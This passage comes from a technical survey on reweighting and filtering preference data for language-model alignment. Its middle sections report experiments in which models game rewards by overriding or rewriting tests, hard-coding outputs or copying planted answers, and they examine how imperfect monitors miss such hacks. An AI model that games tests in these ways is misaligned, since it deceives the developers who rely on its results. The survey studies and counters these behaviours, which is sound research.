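
A developer can also use a small trusted dataset to set the weights. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a reward model that predicts ratings of an answer's different qualities.

The method begins with a provisional weight. It runs the reward model several times on the same answer, randomly disabling different parts of the network each time. If the predictions have a variance of u, the model is uncertain. The disagreement q is the distance from the label to the average prediction, divided by the range of the predictions. The initial weight is

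w⁰ = e^(u − γq)

where γ controls how strongly disagreement counts. Suppose that γ is 1. If the model is uncertain (u = 1) and the label lies close to its average prediction (q = 0.3), the weight is 2.0. If the predictions barely vary (u = 0.01) but the label lies three times their range away, the weight is 0.05. The formula therefore tries to separate hard examples, which it strengthens, from likely errors, which it weakens. Like the loss-based methods, it assumes that a confident model is usually right.

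DORM then refines the weights through two-level optimization, as in Qu and colleagues' method. The upper level adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on about 3,500 trusted validation examples, with a penalty β(w − w⁰)² that keeps each weight near its initial value.

With 50,000 training samples, DORM's 12-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer in 90.5% of the comparisons in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. ArmoRM scored 90.4% with at least ten times as much data. In a separate test of DORM's components, ordinary training scored 85.3%, the initial weights alone 86.4%, the two-level optimisation alone 89.1% and the full method 90.2%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the trusted data. The ordinary model also trained on the 3,500 trusted examples, so a lack of data does not explain its lower score.

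The better reward model also produced better policies. Zhang and colleagues used it to label 40,000 UltraFeedback pairs for DPO. The resulting policy won 61.2% of comparisons against one trained on labels from the unweighted reward model, with a separate reward model as the judge. It won 53% to 55% against policies trained on labels from three strong public reward models.

These results don't show that DORM can identify bad samples, because the implementation gives one weight to each dataset. Zhang and colleagues made this simplification to save computation. In effect, the experiments tune the mixture of five sources:

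| Dataset | Weight at the start | Weight at the end |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Magpie | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| WildGuard | about 0.24 | about 0.24 |
| OpenAssistant2 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| OffsetBias | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the falling weights as a sign of noisy or less reliable data. But OffsetBias, the dataset that lost the most weight, was designed to reduce common biases in models that judge answers. Data that corrects a bias conflicts with the pattern in most of the other data, so it can look like noise unless the validation set also tests for that bias. According to DORM's limitations section, a poor validation set leads to poor weights. A clean validation set with a narrow range of comparisons could cause the same problem.

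### Disagreement treated as error

All these methods favour data that agrees with the starting model, the rest of the dataset, a reward model or a validation set. This is reasonable if people would agree about the right answer after careful thought. But if they have different values, the methods remove or weaken the minority's preferences.

The rate at which raters agree does not distinguish labeling errors from real differences in preference. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of comparisons. If everyone shared the same preference but recorded it wrongly 24.5% of the time, two raters would agree with a probability of 0.755² + 0.245², or 63%, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Agreement would also be 63% if nobody made a mistake but opinion on every comparison split 75.5 to 24.5. Only the first dataset would need correction, since the second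 accurately records a division of opinion.

Zhang and colleagues justify weighting by citing estimates that 19–37% of crowdworkers' preferences are noisy. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers disagreed on 37% of comparisons, the top of that range, so such estimates may count honest disagreement as noise. None of the filtering experiments measured how many of the discarded labels reflected different values.

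Lin and colleagues came closest to examining disagreement directly. They had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from Anthropic's data 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the lowest PD, GPT-4's judgments were unanimous for fewer than 40% of pairs and split 9 to 3 or more evenly for nearly 40%, and GPT-4 matched the original label less than half the time. In the fifth with the highest PD, its judgments were unanimous for more than half the pairs, and it matched 83% of the labels.

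This confirms that low-PD pairs are harder for GPT-4 to judge. It cannot reveal differences between people's values, because all 12 votes came from the same model. Someone with a firm minority view would also vote the same way every time. To study these differences, researchers could ask several people to judge each pair and explain their reasons, then ask them to judge it again later. Random mistakes would often change on the second attempt, while differences in values should persist.

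The risk is greater when a method scores the raters. *RE-PO* treats the correctness of each label as unknown, estimates it together with the rater's reliability, and uses the resulting reliabilities as weights in its training loss. It is meant to handle careless or hostile raters, and a rater of that kind who keeps disagreeing with the others probably deserves less trust.

A simplified method of this kind shows what happens when raters sincerely disagree. Suppose raters label only one type of question, and 70% of them always prefer a blunt answer while the other 30% always prefer a gentle one. The method starts with every rater's reliability set to 90%. In each round, it uses the rater's reliability and the policy's current preference to estimate the probability that each label is correct, retrains the policy with those probabilities as weights, and updates the reliabilities.

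| Round | Weight of a minority label | Policy's preference for the blunt answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before weighting | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

Within four rounds, the method turns a 70/30 split in opinion into near certainty and gives the minority's labels almost no weight. Labels on other questions, where the two groups agree, would slow this down by keeping the minority's estimated reliability higher. A method that estimates reliability separately for each type of question would lose that protection.

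### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can instead fit a separate preference model for each group. In the example, one model would learn a strong preference for blunt answers and the other a strong preference for gentle ones, while a single model would learn 0.70 and suit neither group. The developer then has to know which group each rater belongs to and how to respond to a user whose group is unknown. Splitting the data also makes each estimate less precise. For a group that supplies a tenth of the labels, the random error is about three times as large as it would be with the whole dataset. Fitting separate models also doesn't determine which preferences the developer should refuse to follow.

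Distributionally robust optimization offers protection against shifts in preferences when the developer has only a single policy and no group labels. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* notes that preferences vary with region, demographics and language, and change over time. It develops two versions of DPO designed for such shifts. KLDPO covers preference distributions within a limited KL divergence of the training data. WDPO instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Both did better than standard methods in the paper's tests with shifted preferences.

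Like the ordinary form of robust optimization, KLDPO gives more weight to high-loss labels, which in the example are the ones favoring gentle answers. In an idealized calculation with samples weighted by e^ℓ, the policy's preference for blunt answers falls from 0.70 to 0.60. This protects against the case where a larger share of users prefer gentle answers. But if the 30% of labels favoring gentle answers were mistakes, the reweighting would move the policy further from what everyone wants.

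Another option is to examine difficult cases before deciding what to do with them. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind CompassDPO, propose sending answers to human reviewers when the starting policy and the reward model strongly disagree about them. They argue that the reward model may have information the policy lacks, or both may lack the relevant information. Because these cases are hard to distinguish automatically, they recommend reviewing both kinds.

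For each prompt, the method samples several answers from the policy and standardises two numbers for each answer: its reward and its log-probability under the policy. The absolute difference between the two standardised numbers is the conflict score. A second measure compares how the policy and the reward model rank the whole set of answers. If the rankings disagree enough and the average conflict score exceeds a threshold, the answers go to reviewers. The developer retrains the reward model on the reviewers' judgements and then uses it to train the policy.

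To test the method on safety, Liu and colleagues trained a policy on 7 categories of harm and a smaller reward model on 8, with only one category in common. They used a similar split for helpfulness. GPT-4o or a stronger reward model replaced the human reviewers. The table compares the results of using answers selected from conflicts with those of using the same number selected at random. GPT-4o was the reviewer in both cases, and the stronger reward model measured the results.

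| Task | Conflict threshold | Random answers reviewed | High-conflict answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (lower is safer) | 1.4 | 2.04 | 1.31 |
| Safety (lower is safer) | 1.5 | 1.89 | 1.21 |
| Safety (lower is safer) | 1.6 | −1.46 | −3.53 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | 1.0 | 0.24 | 2.35 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | 1.2 | 0.56 | 2.18 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | 1.5 | 1.06 | 3.31 |

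Without review, the scores were 3.92 for safety and −2.32 for helpfulness. Reviewing high-conflict answers beat random review in all six comparisons. Liu and colleagues also credit the method with better results at higher thresholds, where it needs fewer reviews. But random review also improved at higher thresholds, with fewer reviews, so something other than the choice of answers must explain part of that trend.

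No people took part in the review, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when reviewers disagree with each other. One reviewer's verdict would turn a conflict between models into another binary label, losing the same information as before. Several verdicts per answer would preserve more of the disagreement but cost more.

The method also assumes that an answer is fairly safe to leave unreviewed when the policy and the reward model agree about it. Liu and colleagues defend this by assuming a strong starting policy. But if both models were trained on the judgements of people who like flattery, both may favour a flattering answer, which would then get a low conflict score and not be reviewed.

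## Experiments in which models can cheat

Most studies that directly measure reward hacking use coding or mathematics tasks rather than human preferences. A program can check the answer to each task, but the model can also earn the reward without finding the answer, for example by rewriting the test. Researchers can therefore count how often a model cheats, which win rates in preference experiments don't measure, and see how that count changes when they remove cheating samples from the training data.

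Some findings from these experiments carry over to preference learning. In both settings, a developer removes or downweights suspect samples and hopes that training no longer produces the unwanted behaviour. Detection accuracy carries over less well, because a rewritten test leaves a trace that a program can find, while flattery is a matter of degree and a flattering answer can also be correct. The training methods also differ, since these experiments mostly use supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate written answers) and reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

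### Removing cheats before fine-tuning

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task based on an arithmetic game. The model has to combine several given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes the expression in one file, and a second file holds the test. The model can edit both files, so it can cheat by changing the target or by making the test always pass.

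The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. An answer that earns the proxy reward but not the true one counts as a hack. Reinforcement learning used the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting, but not the true reward.

For the fine-tuning data, OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote about 16,000 solutions, and Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Developers often filter machine-written data this way, but the filter also keeps any cheat that passes. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept, or roughly 190, were cheats. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not solve the problem.

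Only two of eight open models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. Several of the others learned to cheat during reinforcement learning if they were first fine-tuned on the o4-mini solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated right after fine-tuning, so a check at that point would have found little wrong, but reinforcement learning then raised its cheating rate to 96%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed near zero throughout.

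Khalifa and colleagues then removed every cheat from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table compares this with the other treatments they tried on the same model.

| Treatment | Cheating | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats removed before fine-tuning | Near zero | About 0.78, the highest |
| Penalty for cheating during reinforcement learning | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps rising |
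| Mild instruction not to edit the tests | Below 20% | About 0.40 |
| Strict instruction not to edit the tests | Below 20% | Zero |
| Prompt that invites cheating, used only in training | Below 20% | Falls early, then partly recovers |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seems to have learned a particular cheating technique from the examples. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it cheated almost entirely by overriding the test, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without any examples, changed the target instead.

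This is strong evidence for removal, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers could check every solution exactly, so their filter missed nothing. Preference data can't be checked this way. Filtering the fine-tuning data also can't remove cheats that a policy later discovers on its own, as two of the eight models did.

Another experiment by Khalifa and colleagues suggests that an incomplete filter would reduce cheating in some models but only delay it in others. They fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5, 10 or 20% were cheats, then applied reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time at every level, but took longer to get there when the share of cheats was smaller. With 5% cheats, Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating about 19% of the time and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B about 40%. With 10 or 20%, both reached 45 to 52%.

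Cutting the share of cheats from 20% to 5% is roughly equivalent to giving each cheat a weight of 0.21. The study did not test whether soft weights work the same way, but if they do, such a weight would have helped one model a great deal and another hardly at all. The result for Llama resembles the earlier calculation in which a weight of 0.1 delayed learning a bad label but did not prevent it.

An incomplete filter would ideally catch the most harmful cheats, which may not be the most common. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict hacking before reinforcement learning begins, describes a coding environment where some answers pass only the example tests. Many of those answers were ordinary faulty programs and far fewer had hard-coded outputs, but hard-coding eventually dominated training. For the prompt that ranked highest for spreading hacks to other prompts, the answer returned stored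 values for three grid sizes and zero for all others.

### Scoring samples by their gradients

Cheating is harder to filter out when the written answer looks honest. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics prompts that contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. A model can copy the answer and write plausible working that never mentions the ID.

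Their method, GRIFT, scores an answer by how training on it would change the model:

1. It selects the five layers of the network in which the internal representation of the answers changes most from the layer before.
2. It attaches a small set of extra parameters, called LoRA adapters, to those layers. It then computes the gradient of −log π(y|x) with respect to these parameters, where y is the answer with its reasoning and x is the prompt.
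3. It compresses the gradient with a fixed random matrix and rescales the result to length one. This is the answer's fingerprint.
4. It uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the fingerprints into two groups. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 answers nearest the centre of each group and labels the group as hacking or honest.

If d_h is the squared distance from an answer's fingerprint to the centre of the hacking group and d_c the squared distance to the centre of the honest group, the score is

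S = e^(−d_h) / [e^(−d_h) + e^(−d_c)]

With d_h = 0.3 and d_c = 0.9, S is 0.65. A high score means the answer is probably a hack, although the paper's introduction describes the scale in reverse. The score suits sample weighting because a weight multiplies the sample's gradient, and GRIFT compares the directions of those gradients. Two answers with different wording can get similar scores if they would change the model in similar ways.

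Wang and colleagues identified hacks by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one. They counted the original answer as honest if the model still answered correctly, and as a hack if it didn't. They compared detection methods by F1 score, which combines the share of hacks found with the share of flagged answers that are hacks. On coding problems, GRIFT scored about 80%. TRACE, which tests how early in its reasoning a model can give the rewarded answer, scored about 60%, and a language model that read the reasoning scored about 10%.

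GRIFT became less accurate on the mathematics task once more than 90% of answers were hacks, because K-means tends to produce groups of similar size. For the same reason, it would probably also be less accurate at the 1.2% contamination in Countdown-Code.

Wang and colleagues also used GRIFT as a filter. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on prompts with the loophole and stopped before cheating became dominant. They then generated new answers with this model, kept the correct ones, filtered out suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table shows true accuracy, which counts only honest solutions, and accuracy when the prompt contains the hint.

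| Training | Mathematics, true | Mathematics, with hint | Code, true | Code, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts without the loophole | 48.4 | – | 36.5 | – |
| Loophole, no intervention | 5.7 | 67.9 | 16.2 | 81.9 |
| Loophole, stopped early | 30.5 | 42.0 | 19.6 | 49.5 |
| Then fine-tuned on random correct answers | 32.0 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 54.6 |
| Then fine-tuned on answers chosen by TRACE | 35.0 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 67.2 |
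| Then fine-tuned on answers chosen by GRIFT | 37.1 | 45.7 | 23.3 | 32.8 |

The loophole cut true accuracy in mathematics from 48.4% to 5.7%, and the model trained with GRIFT reached 37.1%. Most of the gain over 5.7% comes from stopping early, when the model's true accuracy was 30.5%. GRIFT added 6.6 points, just over a third of the remaining gap to training without the loophole. It scored 5.1 points higher than fine-tuning on random correct answers.

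On code, GRIFT gained only 3.7 points over the early-stopped model, but random selection and TRACE made that model worse. GRIFT also reduced accuracy with the hint from 49.5% to 32.8%, a sign that the model relied on the hint less. Training on correct answers can therefore make a model worse when some of those answers are hacks and the filter doesn't remove enough of them.

The filter left many hacks in the data. In mathematics, 88% of the answers that GRIFT selected passed the test with the wrong hint, compared with 71% for TRACE. The remaining 12% is more than the contamination that led to later cheating in Countdown-Code. Wang and colleagues did not follow the fine-tuning with more reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether those hacks would have spread again.

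The third task, multiple-choice logic questions, has no planted hint. A model can reach the right option by guessing or through bad reasoning, much as a rater can prefer the better answer for a poor reason. Accuracy was 45.6% when training stopped early, 48.3% after fine-tuning on random correct answers, 50.4% with TRACE and 53.5% with GRIFT. With 230 test questions, each figure has a sampling error of about 3 points, so GRIFT's lead is only suggestive.

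### Honest answers that still teach cheating

Even a filter that removes every cheating answer can fail to stop a model from learning to cheat. Moya and colleagues' theorem showed that DPO can learn spurious features from faultless labels, and *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 LessWrong post by the users ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, found that answers free of cheating can teach a model to cheat. The experiment uses simple coding problems with test cases, one of which is wrong. An honest program fails the wrong test, while a program with a special case for that input passes.

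They built the training data in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini answered the problems under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the question) that told it to pass the tests even if it had to add special cases. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten answers per problem and kept one that did not cheat. A language model judged which answers were cheats, and one of the researchers checked many by hand, removing two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 samples.
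3. They deleted the system prompt from the samples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them.

After fine-tuning, the model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before. When the researchers trained on honest answers but kept the system prompt, cheating fell. Deleting the prompt raised cheating nearly as much as training only on cheats with the prompt in place.

They also trained other OpenAI models on honest answers written by GPT-4o-mini. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, which had cheated often before training. Every model cheated more when trained without the system prompt than when trained with it.

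The likely cause is the reasoning that comes before each answer. Half of the samples mention a test case. In 32% the model says it intends to pass the tests, and in 20% it points out that a test is wrong. In one sample, the model considers adding a condition to work around the incorrect tests, then writes the correct program. Once the system prompt is removed, training on such samples teaches the model to think about passing wrong tests without being told to. A commenter on the post suggested that this training teaches a model both to consider cheating and to decide against it. This could explain the fall in GPT-4.1, which may have considered cheating already and so learned mainly to reject it.

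Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that show no visible sign of it. Researchers have mostly found this between copies of the same model. In this experiment the effect also appeared in other models, which suggests that subliminal learning isn't the whole explanation, though it may be why GPT-4o-mini showed the largest increase.

Readers raised several objections, including that the judge might have missed some cheats. The researchers replied that they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, which needs no judge to detect cheating because the model picks between an honest program and a cheating one. However, their labels were perfect only for cheating. One published sample is meant to count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones in ascending order, but it returns one swap for a list that is already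 sorted.

Another objection was that filtering might remove the problems where cheating is easy and leave those where a model talks about cheating but has little opportunity to do it. Drawing ten answers per problem reduces this bias, because a problem on which the model usually cheats can still supply an honest answer. There was also an objection to the claim that the training and test data came from the same distribution. The problems came from the same distribution, but the researchers had removed cheating answers only from the training set.

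The comparison with training on cheats is also less striking than it seems. Those samples kept the system prompt, so they may have taught the model to cheat when told to, but one version of the test didn't tell it to cheat. When the researchers deleted the prompt from the cheating samples as well, cheating rose the most.

The researchers did not train the model on the programs alone, without the reasoning, although several commenters proposed it and the researchers agreed it would be informative. One of the researchers predicted that halving the share of samples that mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. Until someone runs these experiments, the reasoning remains a plausible explanation for the effect. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

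The source of the samples probably explains why filtering worked in Countdown-Code and failed here. The o4-mini solutions came from an ordinary prompt, and the model cheated only when it got stuck, so the honest solutions had little to do with cheating. Here, every answer came from a prompt that encouraged cheating, and the filter checked only whether the final program cheated. A scorer used for weighting could likewise give full weight to answers with good conclusions and bad reasoning.

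A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026), reversed the change of prompts. Models wrote answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then were trained on those answers paired with prompts that permit it. This reduced several kinds of misbehaviour, including flattery, without improving the reward signal. Together, the two experiments suggest that the prompt attached to a sample can matter as much as the label.

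### Screening compared with penalties

In reinforcement learning, new cheats can appear at every step, so a developer has to deal with them as they arise, either by excluding flagged answers from the update or by penalising them. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compares these two methods on programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt states that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the program, but not that the model can replace this function with its own. Before training, Qwen3-4B replaced it in fewer than 0.1% of its answers. After 200 training steps with no intervention, 79% of its answers were hacks.

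The experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable. An answer gets 0.5 points for correct formatting and 3 more for passing the tests. A flagged hack loses 3 points, so it gets the same reward as a wrong answer.

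The table shows how far each reward lies from the average in a group of 16 answers, of which 2 are correct programs, 4 are hacks and 10 are wrong programs. These are the values before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Treatment | Correct | Hack | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.88 | +1.88 | −1.13 |
| Screening | +2.50 | No effect | −0.50 |
| Penalty | +2.63 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

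Without intervention, training reinforces hacks as strongly as correct programs. Screening stops this but doesn't train the model against hacks. The penalty makes hacks less probable, but only if the group contains a correct program, because otherwise hacks and wrong programs get the same reward.

With a monitor that identified every hack, penalties kept the hacking rate at about 0%, and screening kept it at 0.9%. Models trained with either method also programmed better than models trained without the loophole, which the researchers had not expected.

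The small rise under screening came from answers that the monitor did not flag, in which the program solved the problem but also defined its own run_tests(). These answers earned the full reward, so training reinforced writing a replacement test along with the correct solution. They became more common even though no hack contributed to the updates. The penalty didn't apply to them, but it discouraged replacement tests by penalizing the hacks that contained them.

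The researchers also used four imperfect monitors: two versions of the perfect monitor with some labels flipped to reduce accuracy to 90% and 70%, a probe (a classifier that reads the model's internal activations), and a language model acting as judge. They ran each method three times with each of the five monitors, including the perfect one. Hacking rose above 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. If the methods were equally reliable, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that penalties are more reliable.

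Overall accuracy did not determine how well a monitor prevented hacking. The probe was right about 80% of the time during training, and none of its penalty runs led to hacking. The simulated monitor with 90% accuracy had one penalty run that led to hacking, and its average hacking rate was 15%. The judge was right only about half the time but caught 85 to 95% of the hacks. It still protected against hacking when used for penalties, but two of its three screening runs failed. As in the earlier calculation for imperfect scorers, missed samples seem to matter more than false alarms.

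The failed penalty run shows how the size of a penalty should depend on the monitor. If the monitor catches a share c of the hacks and the penalty is P, a hack earns on average

3.5 − cP

A wrong program gets a reward of 0.5, so a hack gets a higher average reward than a wrong program unless the penalty P is larger than 3/c, which is 3.33 when c = 0.9. The actual penalty was 3, which left hacks with an average reward of 0.8, so training continued to favour them over wrong programs. A penalty of 4 would lower that average to −0.1, but a correct program that the monitor flagged by mistake would then get −0.5, less than a wrong program.

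Screening fails differently, because a monitor that flags too many answers can increase the influence of the hacks it misses. If a monitor misses 20 hacks in a batch of 256 answers, they make up 8% of the update. If it also removes 200 other answers, the same 20 hacks make up 36% of the remaining 56. Filtering a preference dataset carries a similar risk if the scorer removes many good pairs along with the bad ones.

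Screening damaged programming ability less than penalties did. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). Screening out a good program by mistake loses one example, whereas penalising it teaches the model to avoid good code. In preference learning, the similar choice is between removing a pair and swapping its label. Cho and colleagues got better results with swapping, which is consistent with the advantage of penalties here.

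### Zero reward in a developer's training

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, reports that it gives confirmed hacks zero reward when training its MiMo-V2.6 models, and that these hacks stay below 2% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task). Zero reward penalizes a hack rather than removing it from training. In a method like GRPO, the hack stays in its group of attempts at the same task and becomes less probable whenever another attempt in the group earns more. The 2% figure covers only hacks that Xiaomi confirmed, and measuring the rule's effect would require a comparison with training without it.

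If 2% of the samples in a fine-tuning set were cheats, that would exceed the share that led Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to hack in Countdown-Code. Cheats in a fine-tuning set have different consequences from cheats among reinforcement learning attempts, because fine-tuning makes every sample more probable, while reinforcement learning does not reinforce an attempt that gets the lowest reward in its group.

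## Audits of the scorers and how their biases reach the weights

In the coding experiments, researchers could check whether a monitor's flags were right. Preference data rarely allow such a check, and many scorers learn from the same labels they are meant to help correct. If the raters favoured flattery, a scorer trained on their choices can learn to favour it too. It then gives less weight to comparisons in which an honest answer won, so the policy trains on less evidence against flattery.

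No study described here traces a scorer's bias all the way into the training weights. Several audits measure what reward models and language-model judges prefer, but the models they tested did not supply training weights, so their findings apply only by analogy. DoRA's classifier did supply weights, but Zhu and colleagues compared win rates with and without it and did not report whether its scores differed between groups of samples. Luo, Cho and Qu, with their colleagues, examined weights used in training, but they looked for deliberately swapped labels, not biases.

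### Random and systematic errors

A scorer's errors do different kinds of damage depending on whether they are related to what the samples teach. For any policy, the weighted average loss is

average loss + Cov(w, ℓ) / w̄

where w̄ is the average weight and Cov(w, ℓ), the covariance, measures whether samples with high weights also tend to have high losses. If the scorer assigns its weights at random, the covariance is zero on average for every policy. Weighted training then has the same target as unweighted training, but reaches it less precisely. If the weights depend on the content of the samples, the covariance can differ between policies and so change which one has the lowest loss.

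In the earlier example of 60 honest and 40 flattering wins, downweighting 40 random comparisons to 0.25 left the preference for honesty at 0.60, while downweighting 40 honest wins to 0.25 lowered it to 0.43. The effective sample size falls from 100 to 78 in both cases, so a developer who monitored only that number would not notice the difference.

Random errors still do harm, because a bad sample that the scorer misses keeps its full weight. Collecting more samples reduces the imprecision from random errors, but it only makes the policy learn a systematic error more precisely.

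### A smaller group with lower scores

Suppose two groups supply 90% and 10% of the samples, and the samples are equally good. The smaller group writes in a way that was rare among the chosen answers in the classifier's training data, so the classifier gives its samples 0.5 and the larger group's samples 0.9. In the earlier example with four sources, DoRA's stabilised terms for these outputs were 1.33 and 3.27. If each sample's score equals its term, the smaller group's share of the total weight is

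(10 × 1.33) / (10 × 1.33 + 90 × 3.27) = 4.3%

The classifier has cut the group's influence by more than half without rejecting any samples. A filter with a cut-off of 0.6 would remove the whole group.

The effect on the policy depends on whether the two groups' samples cover the same prompts. If both groups answered the same question and always disagreed, the policy's preference for the smaller group's answer would fall from 0.10 to 0.043. If the smaller group's samples cover different prompts, no other samples contradict them, and the policy mainly learns them more slowly.

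DoRA's robust loss worsens the imbalance. If every sample has a loss of 2, the smaller group supplies 1.7% of the gradient weight at λ = 4 and 0.09% at λ = 1, the setting that Zhu and colleagues used. The imbalance shrinks as the policy learns from the larger group. While the larger group's loss is 2, a sample from the smaller group needs a loss of 5.6 to have the same weight as one from the larger group. Once the larger group's loss has dropped to 0.5, which may not happen in a short training run, a loss of 1.9 is enough.

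### How good calibration can hide the problem

A developer might test the classifier by comparing its average output with the share of samples that are good. In the two-group example, the average output is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.86. If 86% of the samples in each group are good, the classifier passes this test even though it underrates the smaller group by 36 percentage points. The larger group has nine times as many samples, so overrating it by 4 points cancels the error.

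A stricter test takes all the samples with the same output and checks whether the right share of them are good. This would expose the problem above, because 86% of the samples with an output of 0.5 are good. But the classifier can pass the stricter test too if it gives 0.5 to some weak samples from the larger group, as in this example with 1,000 samples:

| Group | Classifier output | Samples | Good samples |
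|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.9 | 600 | 540 |
| Larger | 0.5 | 300 | 126 |
| Smaller | 0.5 | 100 | 74 |

Exactly 200 of the 400 samples with an output of 0.5 are good, as are exactly 540 of the 600 with an output of 0.9, so the classifier's probabilities are calibrated at every output. In both the larger and the smaller group, 74% of the samples are good, but the smaller group gets only 5.3% of the weight when the scores are used as weights. The classifier can separate good samples from bad ones in the larger group but not in the smaller one, and only a check within each group would show this.

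### Audits for flattery, jargon and other features of style

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, audited reward models and language-model judges for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite that version to remove the exaggeration. Because both answers in a pair are rewrites, a model is less likely to react to signs of rewriting instead of the feature. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, and the majority of three judgements decided each pair.

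The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with about half for random choices. The amount of each feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. On average, then, the models tended to choose answers with exaggerated features, which people slightly disliked. The conflict rate may be somewhat too high, because the formula counts people as preferring the plainer answer unless a majority chose the exaggerated one. A model that chose the exaggerated answer would therefore count as conflicting with people even if they saw no difference.

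Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time; for list formatting, the figure was 65.5%.

A small imbalance of this kind can have a large effect on a scorer. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 54.4% win rate corresponds to a score lead of 0.18. If two answers are otherwise equal, a reward model that has learned exactly this lead will always score the answer with jargon higher. A filter that removes every label the reward model disagrees with would then discard all the comparisons that the plainer answer won, or 45.6% of the total. Weighting each recorded label by the probability the reward model assigns to it would do less harm. Jargon wins would get a weight of 0.544 and plain wins a weight of 0.456, which would raise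 the fitted preference for jargon only from 0.54 to 0.59.

The imbalance in the labels doesn't predict which features the models and people disagree about. Lists had the larger imbalance, but the reward models conflicted with people on only 12.6% of the pairs about lists, because people preferred lists about as much as the models did. For jargon and vagueness, the conflict rate was over 50%. An audit of this kind can find differences between a model and its human judges, but the model would still count as well calibrated if both preferred lists for a poor reason.

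The reward models chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, so comparing averages would have shown no excess sycophancy. But they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the individual pairs. The language-model judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced a reward model with a judge to score samples could therefore introduce a bias that the reward model did not have.

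### Audits for dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), also known as African American Vernacular English. They translated the prompts and answers of 1,843 RewardBench comparisons into AAL, using rules that AAL speakers had checked. They assumed that the better answer stayed better after translation.

All 17 models were less accurate on the AAL version. Average accuracy fell 4 percentage points, from about 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one example, a user asks for a partner's phone PIN. The reward model correctly preferred a refusal in mainstream English, but in AAL it preferred the answer that gave a PIN.

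A drop of 4 points would have little effect on a filter that removes labels the reward model disagrees with. Suppose AAL comparisons make up 10% of a dataset and all the labels are correct. The filter would keep 74% of the AAL comparisons and 78% of the others, so the AAL share would fall only to 9.5%.

The models' scores for single answers are more concerning. On the translated data, all 17 models scored the mainstream version of an answer higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They also favoured a mainstream reply when the prompt was in AAL. This gap cancels out when a scorer compares two answers in the same dialect, but not when it scores each answer separately, as DoRA does.

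Human-written text gave mixed results. Mire and colleagues compared scores for 2,365 AAL texts, mostly Twitter posts, with scores for their mainstream English equivalents. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAL versions higher and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts and looked little like the answers reward models are trained on. The translated texts were closer to preference data but less natural, so the size of the bias on real AAL conversations remains uncertain.

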